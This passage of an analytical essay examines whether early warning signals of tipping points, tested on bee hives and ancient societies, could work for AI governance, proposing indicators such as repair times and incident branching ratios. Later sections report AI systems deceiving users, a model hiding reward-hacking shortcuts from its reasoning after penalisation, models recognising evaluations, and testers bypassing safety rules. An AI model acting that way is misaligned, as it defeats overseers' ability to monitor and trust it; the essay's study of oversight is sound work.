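*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar test using records from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, and the other five had received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes.

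The table shows how well each sign separated the two groups. Each score is on the drone study's scale, so it is roughly the chance that the sign is stronger in a randomly chosen collapsing hive than in a randomly chosen surviving one.

| Sign | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

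Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a colony collapsed, as the theory predicts. But they also rose in colonies that survived, so a beekeeper couldn't have used them to decide which hives needed help. Proverbio and colleagues conclude that a sign can exist without being a useful predictor. The average temperature, which needs no theory of tipping points, predicted collapse a little better.

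With five hives in each group, however, chance would typically move these scores by about 0.19 in either direction, so none of the six can be told apart from 0.5, including the one for average temperature. The study is good evidence that the signs didn't work well enough to be useful in these hives, but it can't show which sign is best.

Computer simulations in the same paper partly explain the failure. A simulated colony slows down as it approaches collapse, so the signs should appear. But a year of simulated data showed no lasting, statistically significant sign at any sampling rate. In much longer records, such a sign took about 1,600 days to emerge, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. The simulated colonies also shrink steadily towards zero without jumping from one state to another, which is why a simple average can be informative.

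How well the warning signs work may also depend on which variable is measured. Bees hold their hive near 35°C in summer, so its temperature is like the drone's flight path, which hardly changed at 10% damage. Van Beers and colleagues recommend measuring what the controller does, which in a hive might be how hard the bees work to heat or cool it. Nobody has tested this comparison, but it could explain why some colonies lost bees for months while their temperature stayed the same.

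### Does the published record exaggerate?

Judging by how many studies report success, the signs seem to work much better than this. Dakos and colleagues screened 887 publications since 2004 and found 229 that applied early warnings to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, 24.7% had mixed results and 4.8% were inconclusive. About 44% of the studies were in ecology and 12% in the social sciences.

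Dakos and colleagues call this record "impressively" positive but warn readers to treat it with caution. Journals and authors prefer positive results, so some failures probably never appeared in print. If researchers published only one in ten of their failures, the eight or so in the review would represent about 80, and the share of successes would fall from 68% to about 52%. Publication bias of that size would make the record much less impressive but would not fully explain it.

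A more serious problem is that, in most of these studies, the researchers already knew that a tipping point had occurred and looked for signs before it. The review counts finding a warning as a success, but it doesn't measure how often the same warning appears when no tipping point follows, so a warning sign that was always present would score 100%. The 67.8% is therefore not the chance that a warning is correct, and the review doesn't include the information needed to calculate that chance.

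Researchers also have many indicators to choose from. The review counts 65, of which 44 appear only once. Studies using the rare indicators tended to report success, while those using common ones, such as variance and autocorrelation, had every kind of result. Some rare indicators may work well because their inventors designed them for a particular system, but others may look good only because nobody has tried them on a second data set.

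Dakos and colleagues still see uses for the signs. Many of the successes come from laboratory experiments, which show that slowing down happens but provide little evidence about messy field data. Researchers can also compare many similar forests at the same time and rank them by how slowly they recover. The ranking could help a government decide which forests to protect first, even if nobody knows how close any of them is to a threshold.

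### Pueblo villages

Archaeologists have looked for the same signs in human societies. The most detailed data come from the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who built with timber. The rings in a preserved beam show the year the tree was felled, so archaeologists can count the trees felled each year over about eight centuries. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses these counts to study five transformations between AD 500 and 1300, when building slumped and people adopted new styles of architecture, pottery and settlement.

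The idea is that a society losing faith in its way of life takes longer to settle down after a bad harvest or an outbreak of violence, and that this affects how much people build. Autocorrelation in tree-felling rose before four of the five transformations, and variance rose too. The team compared these trends with those in 1,000 randomised versions of each record and estimated a 0.38% probability that the whole set of increases was due to chance.

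Drought alone doesn't explain the pattern, because some of the worst periods for growing maize passed without a transformation. The last of the five transformations, in the late 1200s, was an exception, because autocorrelation showed no clear trend beforehand. It was the most dramatic collapse in the data, with the remaining farmers leaving the Four Corners region altogether. The climate also turned sharply worse. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that outside pressures drove this departure, though they admit that its record is short and noisy.

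This evidence has several limitations. Tree-felling is an indirect measure of how people felt about their society, and the team chose the dates of the collapses by eye. They examined only periods that ended in a transformation, so the prosecutor's fallacy applies. They also had no similar society that stayed stable for comparison.

Growth in building might also produce the signs by itself. Suppose building activity always varies by about 30% around its trend, with an autocorrelation of 0.5, and luck determines which beams survive. If archaeologists find an average of 5 beams per year from early in a period and 50 per year from late in it, the measured autocorrelation rises from about 0.16 to 0.41, because luck matters less when there are more beams. The variance also rises, even though the society's rate of recovery hasn't changed. Scheffer and colleagues studied phases when building was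 increasing, and their randomised records would probably not reproduce this effect, because randomising spreads the fluctuations evenly over the whole period.

In another study of the region, *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) compared Mesa Verde, where society broke apart amid violence, with Zuni, where people changed their way of life peacefully and became more inclusive. The variation in settlement size increased markedly before both transformations, though it was much greater at Mesa Verde. A government that saw such a sign would know that change might be coming, but the change could be beneficial.

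### Neolithic farmers

*European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Downey, Haas and Shennan, 2016) examines European farming populations between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. There are no censuses from that period, so the researchers estimated population from the number of radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, assuming that more people left more remains. Autocorrelation and variance both increased before a population collapse in seven of nine regions.

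How surprising this is depends on how closely the two signs are linked. Seven or more of the nine regions would show the pattern by chance 9% of the time if the signs always moved together, but only about 0.1% of the time if they were independent. Both figures assume that each sign is equally likely to rise or fall and that the regions are independent, which neighbouring farming societies may not have been.

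Radiocarbon dates are also imprecise, often by decades, and detecting a change in population can take far more dates than archaeologists have. Downey, Haas and Shennan used simulations to check whether dating errors, uneven sampling or the decay of older remains could have created the pattern, and concluded that this was unlikely. Their checks don't remove the bias from choosing populations that had already collapsed.

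The timing of the warning signs would also have made them hard to use. In an example from IFLScience, the population around Paris grew fairly steadily for over 1,200 years and then crashed about 6,225 years ago. Warning signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, 575 and 75 years before the crash, so people who acted on the first one would have waited more than 20 generations to find out whether it was right.

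A simpler forecast might have done as well. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that populations in most regions boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years, with more booms and busts into the Bronze Age. Someone who knew only this pattern could have predicted when a boom would end to within a few centuries, without calculating any autocorrelation.

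## Could AI governance have warning signs of this kind?

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and inspections meant to control AI's risks. Nobody appears to have tested whether it recovers more slowly before it fails. Researchers have suggested looking for such signs, and some have collected records of AI accidents that could be a starting point. But nobody has turned those records into a warning a government could act on.

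### What a true counterpart needs

To test for such warning signs in AI governance, someone would have to find four things that the engineers had for the damaged drones: a measurable state (the speed of each rotor), small and frequent disturbances (such as vibration and gusts of wind), a known normal level (the undamaged drone), and data that arrived far faster than the damage changed.

Choosing what to measure is difficult, because working safeguards keep the obvious numbers steady. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) reviews models in which people respond to the state of a forest or a fishery. When people protect a forest as it shrinks, their response smooths the record of forest cover and weakens the warning signs in it. In the few models that compare several kinds of data, reliable warning came only from data about people, such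 as the share who favoured conservation or the profits of those harvesting the resource. Real data about people are harder to use, because surveys are usually too infrequent and social media users may not represent everyone else.

By the same reasoning, the number of serious AI accidents is a poor warning sign, since safeguards exist to keep it low. It would be better to watch how hard people and machines have to work to keep it low, as van Beers and colleagues watched the drone's rotors. For example, a regulator could ask how many emergency fixes a company's engineers make each month.

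### What researchers have tried

Park and colleagues suggest watching for slowing recovery in skills that people hand over to AI, but the idea comes from their model and they haven't tested it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists early-warning systems among its open research questions, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still "nascent".

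*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. It compared the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, with California's official records of self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars in California have to report every collision within ten days, and they report how many miles the cars drive. If the database tracked incidents well, the two records would rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.12. The paper also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two records agreed on the phase 15.3% of the time, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. In the database, the average report of a self-driving incident came 170 days late, and 57% of months had no incidents.

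The same study found that self-driving incidents returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months after fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. But incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) jumped in March 2022 and were still high 43 months later, even with adjustments for media attention and the availability of the software. Abraham and colleagues think the two differ because a regulator can stop a few companies from running their cars but can't recall software that anonymous people have copied all over the world. This is a plausible example of a stabilising feedback that exists in one industry and is missing in another. However, the apparent recovery comes from the same news-based record that barely matched the official one, so it may partly reflect reporters losing interest.

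Data on another kind of incident are available faster. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI seemed to deceive its user or pursue a goal against instructions, found by searching the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold, while the number of posts that passed the first, looser screening rose only 1.7-fold. A record like this can be updated every day, but five months of steep growth don't establish a normal level.

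### How long does a repair take?

Researchers can sometimes measure recovery directly. They could measure how long a company takes to fix a reported flaw in an AI system, or how long it takes to return to a safety commitment after breaking it. The dates would come from vulnerability reports, company announcements and safety documents. If these times increased, that would suggest that the people responsible had become less able or less willing to correct mistakes.

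It isn't always clear when a commitment has recovered. The campaign group PauseAI alleges in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google broke promises to governments when it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company published a document about the model's risks weeks after the release, and that one governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". The repair took weeks if any document counts, but longer if the document had to be thorough.

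The average repair time can also rise for a harmless reason. Suppose a company takes 10 days to fix a simple flaw and 60 days to fix a deep one, and 80% of reported flaws are simple. The average is 20 days. Then better testing catches most simple flaws before release, so half of the remaining reports are of deep flaws. The average rises to 35 days, although the company fixes each kind as fast as before and its product is safer.

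The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the company stops fixing deep flaws, the average time for completed repairs falls from 35 days to 10. A regulator should therefore compare flaws of similar difficulty and also track the share still open after, say, 90 days. In this example, that share would jump from zero to half.

### Do incidents set off more incidents?

One AI incident can lead to others. Someone who publishes a way around a model's safety rules may attract imitators, and an AI agent that leaks passwords may make the next break-in easier. Earthquakes and their aftershocks have a similar pattern, which statisticians describe with a Hawkes process. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) divides the events in such a process into "immigrants", which have outside causes, and "offspring", which earlier events set off.

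The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further incidents that one incident sets off directly. If n is below 1, an incident with an outside cause leads on average to

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

incidents in all, including itself. That is 2 incidents when n is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If n stays above 1, incidents multiply until something stops them. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, points out that this growth still takes time, so n can rise above 1 for a while and then fall back, as it does in every wave of an epidemic.

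A rising n is the candidate closest to critical slowing down. In the simplest version of Sornette's equations, if incidents trigger others after an average of one week, a burst of incidents fades at a rate of 1 − n per week. Its half-life is about 1.4 weeks when n is 0.5 and about 7 weeks when n is 0.9. So 1 − n corresponds to the recovery rate, and it reaches zero at the tipping point.

The data would be a dated list of incidents, but more frequent incidents aren't enough to show that n has risen. The average number of incidents per week is μ/(1 − n), where μ is the average number per week with outside causes. The 4.9-fold rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found could mean that outside causes became 4.9 times as common, or that they stayed at the same level and n rose from 0.5 to about 0.9.

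It could also partly reflect better reporting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a database entry. For instance, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it and report it. If each filter lets through 70% of cases, about 12% of harms reach the database. If each lets through 80%, about 26% do, so the count more than doubles with no extra harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that companies investing more in detection find more violations, and that public interest in AI increases the number of reports.

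Clustering has an innocent explanation too, which is that outside causes themselves come in bursts. If μ is constant, a quick estimate of n from counts over long periods is

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

Monthly counts with a mean of 20 and a variance of 80 give an estimated n of 0.5, but a changing incident rate can produce almost the same estimate even if no incident ever sets off another. If the monthly average alternates between 28 after new models come out and 12 in quieter months, the mean is still 20 and the variance is 84, so the estimate is 0.51 when the true n is zero. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) warns that such shifts can push the estimate close to 1. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) adjusts its counts for the economic cycle, which causes the same problem, before estimating n.

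Better methods can separate the two explanations under good conditions. Sornette's method estimates which earlier event probably caused each later one, and compares a temporary rise in n with a temporary rise in outside causes. In simulations where only the outside causes rose, it raised false alarms less than 1% of the time. When applied to South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, it showed that spread within hospitals had collapsed by 28 May, before the number of new cases peaked. Used in real time, it could have shown this a few days earlier than the standard measure.

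However, epidemiologists know roughly how long one MERS case takes to cause another. Sornette found that a wrong assumption about this delay can make a surge with outside causes look like a rise in n. Nobody has a good estimate of the delay for AI incidents, which might range from seconds for software agents to months for human imitators. Incident databases could help by recording what set off each incident, when that is known.

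### Reversals of policy

Governments that repeatedly adopt a safety policy and then drop it may be a counterpart to flickering between two states. This could be tracked using the dates on which laws, executive orders and company policies began and ended. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes one such reversal, in which the United States issued an executive order on safe AI in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. More frequent reversals might mean that support for safety had become too weak to keep a policy in place.

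Frequent policy reversals might also mean only that elections were close. Suppose elections take place every four years, two parties are equally likely to win each one, and each party undoes the other's AI policy. Over ten elections, a country would average five reversals, and it would have eight or more about 5% of the time by chance. A government would therefore need about 40 years to notice even a large change in the rate of reversals.

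Changing a rule can also be a sign of health, as when a regulator tightens a testing requirement, learns that it doesn't work and replaces it. An analyst would have to separate revisions that keep a policy's aim from reversals that abandon it, and people who disagree about the policy would probably also disagree about how to classify a change.

### Failures that companies share

Kolt and colleagues note that many products now depend on the same few large models, so one defect can spread to all of them. They also note that an attack on one model may work on others with a similar design. If companies' models start failing in the same situations, one model becomes a worse backup for another.

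This candidate has the best data, because testers can generate it at any time by giving several models the same 1,000 tasks. Suppose two models each fail 10% of the tasks. Both would fail on about 1% of tasks if their failures were independent, but on 5.5% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 tasks, chance typically moves the 5.5% figure by only about 0.7 percentage points, so testers would easily see the difference.

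Two models' failures can become more alike because the models are improving. Suppose each model fails 100 tasks, 50 of which both fail. Each company then fixes 40 of the failures unique to its own model. Each model now fails 60 tasks, and the shared portion has risen from 50% to 83%, but the number of shared failures is still 50. That number is better to track than the percentage. It measures how well safeguards could replace each other, not how fast anything recovers, so it isn't a sign of critical slowing down, though it might be more useful than one.

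### How much data would it take?

For the classic sign, rising autocorrelation, the records are far too short. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in an estimate, is about √((1 − r²)/N) for an autocorrelation of r and N measurements. Suppose a government publishes a safety index every quarter and its autocorrelation is 0.5. After five years, there are 20 measurements and the standard error is

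√(0.75/20) ≈ 0.19

A rise to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 260 weekly measurements and the same autocorrelation, the standard error would be about 0.05, so the rise would be easy to detect.

But measuring the same index weekly wouldn't achieve this. If half of a disturbance remains after a quarter, about 95% remains after a week, so the weekly autocorrelation is 0.95. When the quarterly figure rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the weekly one rises only to 0.97. If analysts compared five years of weekly data from before the change with five years from after it, the difference would be about one standard error, hardly better than with quarterly data. More frequent measurements help mainly when recovery is quick, as it is with software flaws, and not when a treaty takes years to recover from each dispute.

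Slow reporting adds a false signal. Suppose the number of incidents varies at random from month to month, and reports of each month's incidents arrive evenly over six months. If the numbers are large, the monthly report counts have an autocorrelation of about 0.83 from one month to the next, although the incidents themselves have none. Slower reporting could therefore raise the autocorrelation and be mistaken for a loss of resilience.

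Timing repairs directly needs much less data. If repair times follow an exponential distribution, the usual pattern for random waiting times, then 20 repairs before and 20 after are enough for a rise in the average from 30 days to 60 to be two standard errors. That is weak evidence, but a large company might collect it within months.

Speed matters because over longer periods there may be no normal level to compare with. A five-year record compiled at the end of 2026 would begin before ChatGPT's public release. A safe world long after transformative AI might change more slowly, which would help, but it would also have fewer incidents to count.

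### When companies and models respond to measurement

Unlike lakes, companies change their behavior when someone monitors them. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to whatever a regulation measures, so their paperwork improves while the harm moves somewhere less visible. The paper presents no new data, but the temptation is easy to see. A company with a target for repair times could avoid logging a flaw until it had a fix ready. If regulators punished high incident counts, companies would have a reason to stop looking for incidents.

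AI systems can respond too, even without intending to deceive. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model mentioned fewer shortcuts but took more without mentioning them. Anyone counting the stated shortcuts would have thought the model was improving.

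Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In one of its tests, a leading model almost always considered that it might be in an evaluation. If such models behave better in tests than in real use, test results could stay flat while real behaviour got worse. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier paper from the institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, studies the problem using 25 expert interviews. It covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. These all supply data for the indicators above, so a loss of oversight would weaken several indicators at once.

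Even a good warning sign would be hard to evaluate once people trusted it enough to act on it. If a regulator sees repairs slowing down, hires more engineers and prevents a failure, the record shows a warning with no failure after it, just as it would after a false alarm. Inspectors could avoid some of this difficulty by planting harmless flaws at random times and measuring how long staff took to find and fix them. This would also supply the small, repeated disturbances that the theory requires, as long as neither the staff nor their AI tools could tell the planted flaws from real ones.

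### Thresholds, stress tests and resident assessors

Other methods, such as capability thresholds, don't depend on finding a trend in a long record. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has agreed in advance to consider stronger protections. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and considers whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. In the lake model, a capability threshold would be a limit on phosphorus inflow. It measures the pressure on the system, which is useful even when nobody knows how much resilience is left. But it doesn't measure the strength of oversight, so a model could stay below every threshold while the inspectorate responsible for it lost half its staff.

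A stress test measures resilience more directly, by finding how large a shock a safeguard can withstand. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, government testers once needed minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, although the testers still found a way around every system's protections. The figure also depends on the attacker, and the improvement would be cancelled out if AI tools let attackers search 40 times as fast.

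Outside assessors can see things that aren't in public data. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

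The arrangement was useful almost immediately. METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

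I think resident assessors are the most promising of these methods, because they could also collect the dates and causes needed for the other indicators. But the companies agreed to admit them and could presumably stop, and an assessor who works beside a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions. Resident examiners at large American banks did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008.

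### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues assume that regulators will never have enough information about AI in time. They draw on complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, and propose three principles. Governments should be able to act early and on a large scale, and they should keep adjusting their rules as they learn. When a danger could spread quickly through connected systems, they should act on weaker evidence than usual.

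Regulators have reason to accept weaker evidence because damage can multiply while they wait, whereas the cost of a precaution usually just adds up. Suppose a possible flaw in a widely used AI agent would do $1 million of damage now, and the total would double every week. A $5 million precaution taken now would prevent all of it. If regulators wait six weeks for proof and the flaw is real, the damage and the precaution together cost $69 million. If it isn't real, they spend nothing. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average if the chance that the flaw is real is above 5/69, or about 7%. If the damage grew by only $1 million a week, it would reach $7 million in six weeks, and the chance would have to be above 5/12, or about 42%.

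So even a warning sign with many false alarms could be worth acting on, provided the danger spreads fast and the precaution sacrifices little. Critics of precaution reply that it often sacrifices more of a technology's benefits than it prevents in harm. In the example, a precaution that sacrificed 50 units would make sense only if the chance was above 44%. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to respond, which the calculation leaves out.

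Kolt and colleagues support their case with comparisons to pandemics and climate policy, but nobody has yet tested their principles on AI. They observe that existing AI rules often allow for changes without specifying what information would prompt them. For example, the European Union can add to its list of high-risk uses of AI, but it is unclear what it would need to learn before doing so. The indicators in this section could fill part of that gap if governments attached modest, reversible steps to them. If a company's repair times doubled, a regulator could stop it from releasing new agents for two weeks while inspectors looked for the cause. A false alarm would delay new agents by two weeks, and the inspectors might find out whether the company was neglecting flaws or had begun to find ones that were harder to fix.
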